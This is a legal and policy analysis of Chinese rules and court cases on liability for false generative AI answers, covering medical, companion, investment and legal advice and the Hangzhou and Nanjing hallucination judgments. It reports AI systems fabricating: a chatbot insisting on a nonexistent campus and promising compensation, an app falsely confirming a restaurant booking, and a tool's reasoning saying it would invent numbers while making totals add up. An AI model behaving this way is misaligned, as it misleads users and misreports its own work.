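Section 5.2 of the 2025 standard requires providers to use technical measures to reduce errors and bring answers closer to common scientific knowledge. The assessor checks this by reading the company's rules, which must include accuracy requirements, and its technical plan, which must contain measures to improve accuracy. Nobody has to count the errors, so a provider whose model misidentified one mushroom in three could satisfy this item by describing how it was trying to improve. The Interim Measures take the same approach.

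A stricter check applies to training data. When people label examples to teach a model a task, the provider must inspect a sample from each batch by hand. If the sample contains inaccurate content, the provider must have the whole batch relabelled. This should prevent some errors, but a model trained on accurate labels can still hallucinate.

The fifth group in the risk list brings accuracy into the scored test. Its two risks are content "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception" and content that contains no gross error but can't help the user. The standard connects both with services that have higher safety requirements, and gives medical information, psychological counselling and financial information as examples. (The 2024 document did not include financial information in this part of the list.)

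It is unclear whether these risks count against a general-purpose chatbot. Every provider's question bank must cover all 31 risks, with no exception for general services. The refusal test does have an exception for specialised models, so the drafters could have written one here too. But the list describes inaccuracy as a risk that arises when AI is used for particular types of service. The provider of a general chatbot could include the required 20 questions and still argue that a wrong answer about a mushroom is not a failure, because it doesn't run a medical information service. This narrower reading fits the wording of the risk better, and it leaves general chatbots without any clear test of accuracy.

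Even on the broader reading, accuracy has little effect on the score. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum 20 on inaccurate content, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. A model that got all ten wrong could still score 99%.

Many harmful errors would also be missed because they are not gross enough or not scientific. A chatbot that calls a death cap mushroom edible contradicts common scientific knowledge, but one that invents a deadline for a lawsuit or a university's entry requirement gets a detail wrong that most people don't know.

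### A general chatbot asked a medical question

A general chatbot might answer with a dangerous dose when a user asks how much of a painkiller to take. The provider cannot rely entirely on the argument that it offers no medical service, because the fourth group of risks applies to every service and includes danger to another person's physical or mental health. A strict assessor could fail the answer on that ground, or as "false and harmful information" under the first group.

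The model would still have to give many such answers to fail. A bank of 2,000 questions that meets only the minimum numbers has 90 on inaccuracy, danger to health, and false and harmful information combined. About 45 of them would appear in a sample of 1,000. A model that failed all of these and passed every other question would score 95.5%. The software check is even less likely to catch the wrong dose, since "take 400 milligrams" and "take 4,000 milligrams" contain almost the same words.

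The rules on refusal may even push a cautious provider toward less safe answers. Section 5.2 requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or designed to produce illegal content, and to answer all others. The model must therefore answer a question about a painkiller, and health is among the subjects in the bank of questions that a model should answer. Yet the safest response to an uncertain medical question may be to decline to give a dose. The provider can probably avoid the conflict by having the model explain the risk and send the user to a pharmacist, which is a kind of answer. But the standard does not define a refusal, so an assessor could disagree.

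A provider that openly offers medical information must also show that it has protective measures suited to the risk and the setting, and it can't easily dispute that the accuracy questions apply. Whether a service counts as medical seems to depend heavily on how the provider describes it, because the assessor starts from the provider's account of the fields it serves. This gives providers a reason to describe their chatbots as general assistants, even if they know many users will ask about their health.

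### What a filing number proves

A filing number shows that an identifiable provider submitted the required documents and that the provincial and national regulators allowed the service to open. This helps an injured user work out whom to pursue. It also means that the model probably refused most requests for forbidden content at the time of filing.

Filing allows a service to operate, but it does not mean that regulators have found the service's answers correct. In its December notice, the cybersecurity bureau described filing as an entry procedure, not proof of safety. A provider may still cite its filing in court as evidence of care, but the filing reveals very little about how carefully the provider handled advice on mushrooms or painkillers.

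The number can also become outdated, because providers often update their models after launch. The 2025 standard requires a new in-house safety assessment only after "important" updates, and it doesn't define "important". An update might make the model worse at arithmetic, including dose calculations, while leaving it just as good at refusing political questions.

An app can also introduce errors. If a pharmacy connects a filed model to an outdated list of medicines, the chatbot may repeat a mistake from the list that no test of the original model could have found. The rules require the pharmacy to display the model's name and filing number, which a customer could easily mistake for an official endorsement of the advice.

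The documents behind a filing can count against the provider. The cybersecurity bureau warned that inspectors may treat a company's written safety rules as evidence of mismanagement if the company can't show that it has carried them out. For example, a provider might promise in its filing to check answers about poisonous species against a reliable database. If it never built the check and a user then ate a poisonous mushroom, the filing would show that the provider had already recognised the danger.

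## Do stricter rules apply to medical, psychological, financial and legal advice?

Chinese law sets stricter rules in all four fields, but most of these rules apply to hospitals, brokers, lawyers and companies that sell a product for a professional purpose. A general chatbot can answer many of the same questions without a professional licence, as long as its answers count as information. Under Article 23 of the Interim Measures, providers must obtain any licence that a statute or administrative regulation requires for their service. The article creates no new licence, so the limits come from the rules of each profession.

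Health is probably where people rely on chatbots most heavily. *AI热潮下医患问诊之变与辨* (崔 and 孟, 2026) reports that one AI assistant receives 20 to 30 million health questions a day. China's hospitals together handled about 12.69 million patient visits a day in the first eleven months of 2025.

### What only a doctor may do

Only a licensed medical institution may diagnose and treat patients online, under Article 5 of the health authorities' *互联网诊疗管理办法（试行）* (2018). The institution must use doctors registered with it. These doctors may see returning patients with certain common or chronic diseases, or serve people who have signed up with a family doctor.

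The National Health Commission and the traditional medicine regulator added rules on AI in *互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）* (2022). Under Article 13, AI software may not pose as the doctor or take the doctor's place. Under Article 21, the doctor must write each prescription personally, and the institution may not use AI to generate prescriptions automatically. Software can still assist, and the October 2025 opinions on AI in healthcare from the National Health Commission and four other agencies promote tools that check a prescription before the pharmacy fills it (国家卫生健康委, 2025).

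The ban on automatic prescriptions binds medical institutions, so it doesn't directly apply to a technology company that runs a chatbot. It also covers only prescriptions, so it wouldn't apply if a chatbot told a user to take ten times the safe dose of a common over-the-counter painkiller.

A company without a medical licence is not allowed to offer online diagnosis and treatment, and it takes a legal risk if its chatbot does so. Article 336 of the Criminal Law punishes illegal medical practice in serious cases, and Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026* (2026), a guide by lawyers at the firm Zhong Lun, lists this offence among the risks for digital health businesses. But Article 336 covers a person who practises without a doctor's qualification, a description that fits a company badly when its software produced the answer and no employee saw it.

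Article 34 of the 2022 rules sets out who is legally responsible when a hospital's online service goes wrong. An internet hospital with its own licence is responsible for itself. If it is only a second name for a physical hospital, the physical hospital is responsible. Technology partners are responsible according to their cooperation agreement with the hospital. According to the Chambers guide, the treating institution may seek reimbursement from the software's maker if the product was defective. However, the guide says that existing rules don't clearly divide liability among hospital, doctor, software maker and platform, and that the courts have not yet produced an authoritative precedent.

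### Where health information ends

For everyone else, the limit depends on what counts as diagnosis or treatment. The implementing rules for China's regulations on medical institutions define the two together, as judging and treating disease by means such as examinations, drugs, instruments and surgery. Explaining generally how a painkiller works falls outside this definition. Telling a patient what illness they have and recommending a drug for it comes much closer, although the provider could argue that a chatbot does not examine patients.

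Liu Yuanli, a professor at Peking Union Medical College and a counsellor to the State Council, suggests a more practical division in 邓's *AI问诊渐热 催生医疗新考题* (2026). He would let AI work alone on health education, organising symptoms, directing patients to the right department and explaining test reports, but would let only licensed doctors diagnose, prescribe or draw up treatment plans. This is an expert's view, not a legal test, and Liu wants officials to clarify the status of AI medical products and the limits of responsibility. His categories overlap, because a chatbot can hardly explain an abnormal blood test without mentioning the diseases that might have caused it.

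A Beijing paediatrician told 邓 about a six-year-old girl with a history of asthma. Her parent typed "allergy, asthma, cough" into an AI service, which diagnosed an acute asthma attack and suggested nebuliser treatment. The doctor heard signs of pneumonia and recommended a blood test and a chest X-ray, but the parent refused the tests and took home only the nebuliser drugs. Two days later the girl was back with a fever and laboured breathing, and doctors confirmed pneumonia. 崔 and 孟 tell an almost identical story about a three-year-old boy in Zhejiang, so the two accounts may not be independent.

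Under Liu's division, the AI service had clearly gone beyond providing information. Holding its provider responsible would still be difficult, because the parent had received better advice from a doctor and rejected it. A rule that kept chatbots away from individual cases would also have drawbacks. 崔 and 孟 also describe a man in Wuhan who uploaded his mother's laboratory results to understand the terms and learned that one value was critical. He then consulted doctors online.

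Doctors have also begun to lend their names to AI. An AI double of a Shanghai obstetrician answered more than 700,000 questions from 160,000 people in six months, while he usually sees 20 patients a day. Article 13 would prevent the double from conducting an online consultation in his place, so it can only provide information, but nobody has defined precisely where information ends and consultation begins.

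In its policy opinions, the National Health Commission (国家卫生健康委) encourages AI health consultation as a new line of business. It also calls for supervision graded by a product's users, purpose and risk, but leaves the assessment standards for later.

Other documents have begun to fill in the details:

- A draft national guide of June 2026 would keep doctors as the decision-makers in medical practice, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026).
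- The Internet Society of China's technical standard for health consultation agents, *医疗健康行业智能体 健康咨询技术要求* (2025), took effect on 26 January 2026. It is an industry body's standard and does not bind providers by itself.
- The health authorities may merge the 2018 and 2022 rules into one instrument, according to Chambers. Beijing is already running a pilot for online first visits, which the current rules prohibit.

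### When software becomes a medical device

Some software is itself a medical device, and its maker has to deal with the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) or a local regulator before selling it. The main test is intended use. Chambers explains that standalone software counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosis, treatment, monitoring, prediction or rehabilitation. A fitness or wellness app that makes no medical claims is an ordinary consumer product.

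| Class | What the maker must do |
|---|---|
| I (lowest risk) | File the product |
| II | Register it with the provincial regulator |
| III (highest risk, such as most AI that helps diagnose cancer from images) | Register it with the NMPA |

Under the NMPA's 2021 guideline on AI medical software, whether software is a medical device also depends on the data it uses. It is one if its core function is to analyse data from medical devices, such as scans, for a medical purpose, but not if it works on patients' own descriptions of their symptoms or on the conclusions of test reports.

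An app that reads a diabetic user's glucose monitor and recommends an insulin dose would probably need Class III registration, because it analyses device data and guides medication. A chatbot that answers a typed question about the same dose would probably need no registration, though a wrong answer could be just as dangerous.

Once a product is registered, its maker usually also has to register any update that changes how well the algorithm performs, which is a heavy burden for a language model that its developer adjusts every few weeks. Companies therefore have a reason to stay out of the category, and according to the Chambers guide, enforcement often targets regulated software misclassified as a wellness app. The guide describes the classification of language-model assistants in hospitals as underdeveloped, though their status depends on intended use.

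### Emotional support and companion services

Psychotherapy is a medical activity in China. The Mental Health Law requires it to take place in a medical institution and bars counsellors from diagnosing or treating mental disorders. But many people turn to AI for comfort or company rather than therapy. On 10 April 2026, the CAC and four other bodies issued rules for services that offer this, the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, which took effect on 15 July.

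The new rules cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public sustained emotional interaction. Article 2 excludes customer service, factual question-answering, work assistants, education and research, provided they involve no such interaction. The rules therefore don't cover a general chatbot answering a question about a painkiller, but they may cover one that plays a character the user confides in every night. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the definitions as imprecise and calls for separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

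Some large companies cut back agent features before the rules took effect. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were withdrawing user-created agents. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) also names Yuanbao among the platforms that suspended agent features.

Providers may not generate content that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide or self-harm. When a user shows extreme emotions, the provider must promptly produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. When a user clearly indicates suicide, self-harm or another threat to life, the provider must step in to help and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The same duty applies when the provider discovers that a user faces or has suffered a serious financial loss, so a companion service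 must step in if it learns that a user is about to send their savings to a fraudster.

The CAC's draft of December 2025 required a person to take over the conversation whenever a user explicitly spoke of carrying out suicide or self-harm. The final rules dropped this requirement without putting anything specific in its place. Providers can now choose how to intervene, and some may rely on automated help and an automated message to the user's emergency contact. Human takeover would have been expensive for services with millions of users, but dropping it removes a safeguard, because a trained person can ask questions and judge how urgent the danger is.

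Providers may not flatter users into a dependence that damages their real relationships, or make replacing social contact an aim of the service. When a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must prominently remind them that they are talking to AI. After every two hours of continuous use, it must also remind every user how long they have been using the service.

Providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual relative or partner. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other human-like services. Providers must identify minors and switch them to a special mode that lets guardians receive safety alerts, block characters and limit spending.

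The draft prohibited leading users into unreasonable decisions through misleading information, among other means. The final Article 8 refers instead to psychological manipulation and similar methods, and requires harm to the user's rights. This change matters particularly for bad advice. Suppose a companion service wrongly tells a user, without manipulation, that it is safe to stop taking an antidepressant suddenly. The draft's wording would have fitted that answer better. Under the final text, the user would have to rely on the broader ban on content that damages users' physical health, whose stated examples are encouraging suicide and self-harm.

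Companion services must also submit a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office at launch, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must address how the provider identifies and handles users in crisis, which the general tests for generative AI barely cover.

The fines are small. Where no statute or administrative regulation sets a penalty, regulators can fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. The fine rises to 100,000–200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life or health and causes harm. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at about 30,000 US dollars. Regulators can also order a provider to stop the service, which would worry a large company far more than a fine.

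Article 31 requires companion services that touch on fields such as health or finance to comply with those sectors' rules too. The draft also listed legal services, but the final version does not. This changes little, because a ministry rule cannot exempt anyone from a statute on lawyers.

### Investment advice

Under the Securities Law, as revised in 2019, only firms approved by the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) may provide securities investment consulting. The CSRC's 2012 rules on stock-picking software define what is regulated more clearly than any medical rule does. They cover software that analyses a particular security as an investment, forecasts its price, recommends which securities to choose or advises when to trade. Anyone who supplies such software and profits from it, directly or indirectly, needs a licence. The rules don't cover software that only collects market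 news or past prices.

A chatbot can therefore explain what a bond is, but telling a user to "buy this share before Friday" is investment advice. The provider of a free chatbot could argue that it earns nothing from the recommendation. This argument is weaker if the provider charges a subscription, and very weak if a broker pays the provider for new customers. China's 2018 opinions on asset management also require a licence for investment advice given by AI, and forbid non-financial companies from using automated advice to get around the limits on their business.

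A licensed broker that puts a chatbot in its app keeps its duties to the customer. The Securities Law requires securities companies to learn about an investor's finances and experience, offer suitable products and services, and compensate the investor for losses caused by a breach of these duties. If the broker's chatbot recommends a highly speculative share to a cautious pensioner, the pensioner can rely on that provision. Someone who loses the same money on a general chatbot's tip has no broker-customer relationship to rely on. The regulator may punish the provider for advising without a licence, but a fine does not compensate the user.

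### Legal advice

Chinese law reserves much less legal work for professionals. Under the Lawyers Law, as amended in 2017, a person without a practising certificate may not provide legal services in the name of a lawyer or, unless another law allows it, represent or defend people in court. Neither rule bars ordinary legal advice, so a chatbot may explain a limitation period or draft a contract without a licence, but a provider that sells it as an "AI lawyer" risks breaking the first rule.

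This freedom leaves users with less protection when the advice is wrong, because someone who gets it directly from a chatbot has no law firm to sue. If a lawyer gives a client a deadline that a chatbot invented, the law firm must compensate the client for losses caused by the lawyer's fault. The firm can recover the money from the lawyer only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

### The same dose question put to three services

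A user might ask a hospital's own AI assistant, a specialised health app and a general chatbot how much of a common painkiller to take, and all three might answer 4,000 milligrams when the right answer is 400.

| | Hospital's assistant | Specialised health app | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licence | The hospital has one | The company needs a licensed partner to offer diagnosis or treatment | None, so it must keep to information |
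| Ban on AI replacing the doctor | Applies to online consultations | Applies to the partner's online consultations | Does not apply directly |
| Scored questions on accuracy before launch | Apply if it is open to the public | Apply | Open to dispute |
| Medical device rules | Depend on intended use and data | Depend on intended use and data | Unlikely to apply |
| Most obvious party to pursue | The hospital | The app company, and the partner if its doctor approved the answer | The provider |

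The hospital has the strictest duties. If its AI assistant works out a dose during an online consultation, rather than passing on one that the patient's doctor chose, it takes the doctor's place, and the patient can point to a breach of the 2022 rules. The patient will also find evidence more easily, because Article 19 requires institutions to keep the text of online consultations for at least three years. Chambers notes that clinical institutions can't disclaim professional medical liability, so the hospital can't avoid this liability by contract.

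The health app's position depends on how far it involves doctors. 崔 and 孟 describe an app that lets users ask a doctor from a top-tier hospital to review the AI's answer. In test data, 15% of users chose the review, and the doctors agreed with the AI more than 90% of the time. That is reassuring for those users, but the other 85% got no review. If doctors would have disputed 5% of the unreviewed answers, 42,500 doubtful answers in every million would have reached users unchecked. The review also creates a legal difficulty, because a doctor who diagnoses a new patient this way is conducting a first visit online, and the 2022 rules require the doctor to stop and send the patient to a physical hospital.

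A general chatbot that gives a wrong dose is subject to the lightest rules. Its provider, like any other, must take effective measures to improve accuracy, but no medical regulator has licensed it and no doctor is responsible for the answer.

Marketing can change which rules apply, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the provider adds a tab called "AI family doctor" and advertises it to parents of sick children. The stricter pre-launch checks for medical information services would then clearly apply. The medical claims would also make the device rules more likely to apply, although a service that works only from typed symptoms might still fall outside them. The advertising itself could be unlawful. According to Chambers, the market regulator has acted against misleading claims such as "AI doctor" and "AI diagnosis with 99% accuracy". Small print calling the answers "for reference only"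 is unlikely to offset such claims.

These rules give providers another reason to call a product a general assistant, and may discourage them from hiring doctors to check its answers. The graded supervision proposed by the National Health Commission (国家卫生健康委) could correct this, but only if regulators look at what users ask as well as what the provider says the product is for.

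## How have Chinese courts ruled on false AI answers?

Chinese courts have decided few cases about false AI answers, and two dominate the discussion. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a claim by a user whose chatbot had given him false information about a university. Two courts in Nanjing held the search company Baidu liable for an AI answer that wrongly gave a practising lawyer a prison record. Only the Hangzhou case was about advice, and the user could not prove that the advice had caused him any loss.

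### The promise of 100,000 yuan

*全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (宋 and 吴, 2026) gives the fullest account of the Hangzhou case. A man surnamed Liang registered with a general-purpose chatbot in March 2025, after accepting its user agreement. On 29 June he asked about applying to a university, and the chatbot gave him inaccurate information about one of its campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot kept answering that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if its content was wrong. After he pasted in admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot conceded the error and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court.

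Liang sued, but for only 9,999 yuan. He argued that the false information had misled him and that the chatbot had promised compensation. The company replied that a model's output did not express the company's will, that it had taken enough care, and that Liang had suffered no actual loss. The court dismissed the claim. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

Reports differ on what the chatbot got wrong. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes a campus that did not exist. According to Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, the chatbot gave the wrong location for the main campus, and Liang was asking on behalf of a sibling. 黎 (2026), in *AI宣称说错就赔10万元，有人当真索赔近万元，法院判决：承诺无效*, also refers to the main campus. These versions are compatible if the chatbot placed the main campus somewhere the university has no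 buildings. The detail about the sibling matters more because, if somebody else was applying, Liang had no university place of his own to lose, yet his claim included a missed chance to apply.

The reports also give different dates for the dismissal. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, puts it in January 2026. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, puts it in December 2025 and cites a court announcement of 29 December that the judgment had taken effect. January must therefore be wrong. The parties had 15 days to appeal, and a first-instance judgment takes effect only after that period, so the court probably ruled by mid-December. The judgment was still unpublished in February 2026, and the published accounts rely heavily on the court's summary.

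### Can a chatbot bind the company behind it?

The court held that a chatbot cannot make a binding promise or act as the company's agent, representative or messenger, because the law does not recognise AI as a person. It also found that the promise did not count as the company's own. The company had not used the model to set or communicate any such commitment, and had never indicated that it would honour whatever the model generated. Social expectations and business practice also gave Liang no good reason to trust a randomly generated promise.

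An AI is not a legal person, but that does little to settle whether a company is bound by its chatbot's promises. That depends on the job the company gave the software. A vending machine isn't a person either, but its owner still has to supply the drink because the owner installed the machine to sell drinks. The company did not set up the chatbot Liang used to settle compensation claims. A retailer that installs a chatbot to handle refunds has arguably given it that job, so a customer whom it promises a refund would have a much better case. The Hangzhou court left room for this argument by limiting its holding to the circumstances before it.

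The point about trust also holds on these facts, because an offer of 100,000 yuan for a mistake about a campus is absurd, but other promises are easier to believe. 法治日报's *部分用户使用人工智能却被“幻觉”误导* (2026) describes a consumer in Zhenjiang who asked an AI app to reserve a restaurant table in May 2026. The app confirmed the booking, listed the arrival time and number of guests, and told the consumer to mention the reservation at the door. The restaurant did not take bookings through the app, and the app's customer service admitted that it had no way to pass information to third parties.

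Many people would reasonably believe that an app can book a table. In the same article, Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law says that a platform can't use hallucination as an excuse if it failed to take due care or led users to rely on it unreasonably. When the newspaper's reporter later tried the app, it replied that it could not make bookings but could explain how to make one. So the false confirmation was avoidable, at least once the company knew about it.

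### Why Liang had to prove fault

Without a binding promise, Liang had to rely on tort law, which deals with wrongs outside a contract. The court applied Article 1165 of the Civil Code, the ordinary rule of fault liability. It refused to apply product liability because the Interim Measures call generative AI a service, and gave four reasons, which 宋 and 吴 set out:

- The service has no specific, fixed use and no workable standard for inspecting its quality.
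- The information it generates is not normally highly dangerous.
- The provider can't sufficiently foresee or control what the model generates.
- Liability without fault might burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry.

The reason about fixed use is stronger than the one about danger. A chatbot does lack a fixed use, and a judge of the Hangzhou court adds that no output can be reproduced exactly, whereas a traditional product has a stable form and function. But product liability does not depend on a product being highly dangerous, and the Civil Code has separate rules for highly dangerous activities. For example, the maker of a defective chair is liable even though chairs are not highly dangerous.

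The argument about control is less true of a whole class of answers than of any single answer, because a provider can predict that its model will misplace some campuses, even if it can't predict which ones. It may also be able to catch errors as they happen. 工人日报's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026) reports that when a woman in Beijing asked an AI tool to complete a table, its displayed reasoning included a statement that it would fill in random numbers but make the totals correct. A provider could use software to detect such statements and withhold the table.

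The fourth reason is a policy choice, and a legislature might choose differently. For now, fault-based liability is also the ordinary rule under the 2026 Opinions.

### A purely economic loss

Liang said he had lost the chance to apply and had borne the costs of checking the information and pursuing his rights. The court then classed all of this as pure economic loss. If a defendant damages an "absolute" right, such as a right in one's person or property, a court can infer from the damage itself that the conduct was unlawful. The court held that this inference is not available for economic loss, so Liang had to show that the company had breached a duty of care.

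Article 1165 protects "civil rights and interests" in general and does not draw this distinction, but there is a good practical reason for it. One false statement about a share price can cost thousands of readers money, and a provider that had to compensate every loss merely because it occurred could face claims of almost any size. Physical injuries are less likely to multiply this way.

The distinction favours the user who ate the poisonous mushroom, because life and health are rights of the stronger kind. Fault would still have to be shown in that user's case. The person who bought a worthless share would be treated like Liang.

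### The provider's duties

The court said a provider's duty of care must change as the technology develops. It used dynamic systems theory, in which a judge weighs several factors together instead of applying a fixed list of conditions. It then identified three duties.

| Duty | What the provider must do | Finding in Liang's case |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Strictly review "toxic", harmful and illegal information that the law prohibits | The campus information was inaccurate but not prohibited |
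| Warning | Tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and warn them directly when major interests are at stake | The company met the duty with notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface |
| Reliability | Use measures customary in the industry to make answers more accurate | The company met the duty with retrieval-augmented generation and other safeguards |

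Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in a comment published with the report by 宋 and 吴 that a provider is at fault as soon as its model generates prohibited content, but only has to make a reasonable effort to ensure accuracy. This distinction matches the structure of the Interim Measures.

The court imposed no general duty to check whether answers are true. According to CTILS, the court reasoned that a general chatbot receives a huge number of unpredictable questions from every field, and that reviewing every answer for accuracy is beyond current technology. That is a convincing argument against having to check every answer, but a provider could still check some kinds. Liang asked his question in late June, when school leavers across China are choosing universities. A provider could easily foresee many such questions, and universities publish their addresses, so it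 might have been reasonable to expect the chatbot to consult an official source before describing a campus.

Retrieval-augmented generation is supposed to do roughly this by searching for relevant documents and giving them to the model to use in its answer. The company had adopted the technique, but the chatbot still got the campus wrong and repeated the error after Liang challenged it. The court seems to have asked whether the company had the usual safeguards, not whether they worked in this conversation. An injured user would therefore need evidence about the provider's systems in general as well as a copy of the chat.

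CTILS says the measures must bring reliability up to the market average. A court can apply this standard without deciding technical questions itself, but the standard is low if the whole industry is unreliable. If every chatbot misidentified one mushroom in ten, a provider with the same error rate might satisfy it. The court also counted it in the company's favour that it had completed its filing and security assessment. These deserve little weight in judging reliability, because the tests done for a filing hardly measure accuracy.

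The duty to warn is more useful to an injured user. A general notice was enough for Liang, but CTILS reports that professional questions involving personal or property safety call for a conspicuous warning at the right time and place. On this reasoning, a chatbot that calls a wild mushroom edible should warn the user in or beside that answer, and small print on the welcome page would not be enough. It is debatable whether "property safety" covers a bad investment. The finding that a general notice was enough for Liang is also open to question. The company warned him in its notices that answers might be wrong, but its chatbot offered him money if this answer was wrong. Published accounts of the judgment do not show the court weighing the notices against that offer.

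Services in fields such as healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship must meet higher technical requirements and take special safety measures. The court described Liang's chatbot as a conventional service for writing and finding information, and did not have to decide what happens when such a service answers a medical question.

### No proof of harm

Liang offered no effective evidence that he had missed a chance to apply or incurred any cost. The court also found no causal link. It applied the adequate causation test, which asks whether such conduct would ordinarily lead to such harm, and concluded that the false information had not materially affected any decision about the application.

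This is the firmest part of the judgment. Liang spotted the error during the conversation and found the correct information himself, so he can hardly have relied on the chatbot. Without harm, his tort claim would have failed whatever the provider's duties were. The result therefore did not depend on the duties the court laid down, and a court faced with a badly injured user may want to reconsider them. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers leave open what further safeguards a provider would need if a hallucination led to death or mental harm, especially among children, older people or other vulnerable users.

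If a school leaver had instead believed the chatbot, applied to the university because of the invented campus and then given up the place after learning the truth, they could show real harm and a plausible causal link. The claim might still fail, because the loss would be economic and the provider would have given the same warnings and used the same safeguards.

### The lawyer and the three-year sentence

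Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, often searched for his own name. 红星新闻's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026) reports that in September 2024 he found Baidu suggesting searches such as how many years he had been sentenced to and when he had left prison. On 30 September he followed one to Baidu's "AI smart answer", where he read that the lawyer Li Xiaoliang had been sentenced to three years in prison for the crime of causing an explosion, and saw a photograph of himself in his lawyer's robe.

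The cause of the error is not entirely clear. 人民法院报's *“AI幻觉”编造罪名，平台被判担责* (2026) says that the AI made up the criminal sentence and that no such judgment exists. But 红星新闻 described a screenshot that included a link titled as a criminal judgment against a Li Xiaoliang for causing an explosion, and Baidu said that its model had matched the lawyer's photograph to a source about someone of the same name. If Baidu was right, the model confused two people, but the lawyer was innocent in either case. When he asked the same feature how long he had been out of prison, it replied that he was still practising and that it had no information about any imprisonment.

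Li Xiaoliang sued in the Jiangbei New Area court in Nanjing. He wanted Baidu to delete the false statements and pay more than 450,000 yuan for lost working time, mental distress and lost business. He also asked for an apology at the top of Baidu's homepage for eight months, according to 法治网's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026).

Baidu said that its answers drew on third-party websites and depended heavily on the user's question. It argued on appeal that the key words in this question were the name and "sentenced to how many years", and that "lawyer" was minor. It also said that it could not have foreseen the damage, that the technology was at an early stage, and that it should be protected by "technological neutrality", the principle that a company supplying a neutral tool is not responsible for everything the tool is used to do. Li Xiaoliang replied that he had not thought of the question himself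 but had clicked on Baidu's suggestion.

The court found Baidu at fault because it had used AI to combine text and a photograph into a publicly accessible answer that clearly pointed to one man and was bound to lower his reputation. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment. 人民法院报 explains that the AI answer went beyond the "information integration" of a traditional search engine and became "content output". A provider that actively processes and then publishes information has a higher duty to review the content and control the risk. The court held that the search suggestions did not infringe the man's rights, although they had led him to the false answer.

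Foreseeability was the weakest part of Baidu's defence. Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University, says in the same report that a company offering AI answers to the public should foresee errors about criminal records and other sensitive personal matters, and should have filters, fact checks and a quick way to correct mistakes. This is the earlier argument about classes of answers, and it succeeded in Nanjing even though nobody could have predicted this particular answer about this lawyer.

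### An apology but no money

The court ordered only a written apology. Baidu had already removed the false answer, so the judges saw no need to order its deletion. They refused compensation because Li Xiaoliang had not submitted evidence of his losses. 人民法院报 adds that the court considered the early state of the technology and Baidu's later corrective steps, and did not want one case to discourage innovation.

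The lack of evidence justifies refusing the claims for lost work and business. The other considerations are less convincing, because a lawyer who loses a client over a false criminal record loses the same fee no matter how new the technology is. Compensation for mental distress is a separate question, because the Civil Code allows it only for serious mental harm.

Legal scholars had already questioned whether an apology is the right remedy. In *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, 徐 (2025) argues that compensation for infringing AI output should generally be low, because conversations with a machine spread falsehoods less widely than ordinary publication. 徐 considers apologies unsuitable and proposes that providers instead send a correction to the users who saw the false content, or publish one on a dedicated page. The Nanjing remedy, a letter to Li Xiaoliang, did neither, so it would not inform a potential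 client who had read that he was in prison.

Baidu missed the judgment's ten-day deadline for the apology letter and sent it only after Li Xiaoliang had applied for compulsory enforcement. By 22 September 2026 he had received the letter, in which Baidu attributed the error to hallucination and the early state of the technology, and Baidu had applied for a retrial. 红星新闻 found that Baidu's chatbot no longer answered questions about him, though it answered questions about other lawyers. Blocking a name is a crude way to prevent defamation, and a lawyer may lose business if potential clients can't find him.

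### Why the results differ

The cases differ in several ways, and not all of them matter to a user who has received bad advice.

| | Liang | Li Xiaoliang |
|---|---|---|
| Where the false answer appeared | A conversation with one user | A public search service |
| Whom or what it described | A university campus | The claimant himself |
| Interest at stake | Money and opportunity | Reputation |
| Complaint | Objected to the chatbot | Complained repeatedly to the company |
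| Harm | None proved | Damage to reputation, but no proven financial loss |
| Result | Claim dismissed | Written apology |

A commentary in 工人日报 explains the results by how much control each provider had and how deeply it processed the information. This is hard to accept as the main explanation, because Liang's chatbot also wrote its own text and probably did at least as much processing as a search engine that summarises web pages. If "content output" brings a higher duty of review, it should for both companies.

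The interest at stake better explains why the two courts reasoned differently. Reputation is a personality right, so the Nanjing court could start from the damage, while the Hangzhou court had to start from the provider's duties. The judgments are also easier to reconcile if defamation counts as prohibited content. The Interim Measures forbid infringing a person's reputation, so Baidu's answer would fall under the first of the Hangzhou court's duties, which providers must meet strictly. The answer about the campus in Liang's case fell under the milder duty of accuracy.

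This gives the user who ate the mushroom an argument. The clause that protects reputation also forbids providers to endanger others' physical or mental health, and 人民法院报 quotes the whole clause as the baseline for providers. If a false criminal record breaches it, an answer that puts someone in hospital might too. No Chinese court has accepted this argument for mistaken advice, and a cautious judge might instead hold that poisoning, like a false criminal record, is a risk serious enough to require special checks.

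Publicity matters less in claims over bad advice than in defamation claims, because a falsehood can damage someone's reputation only if it reaches other people. A user injured by relying on bad advice, such as a wrong dose, does not need to show that anyone else saw the answer.

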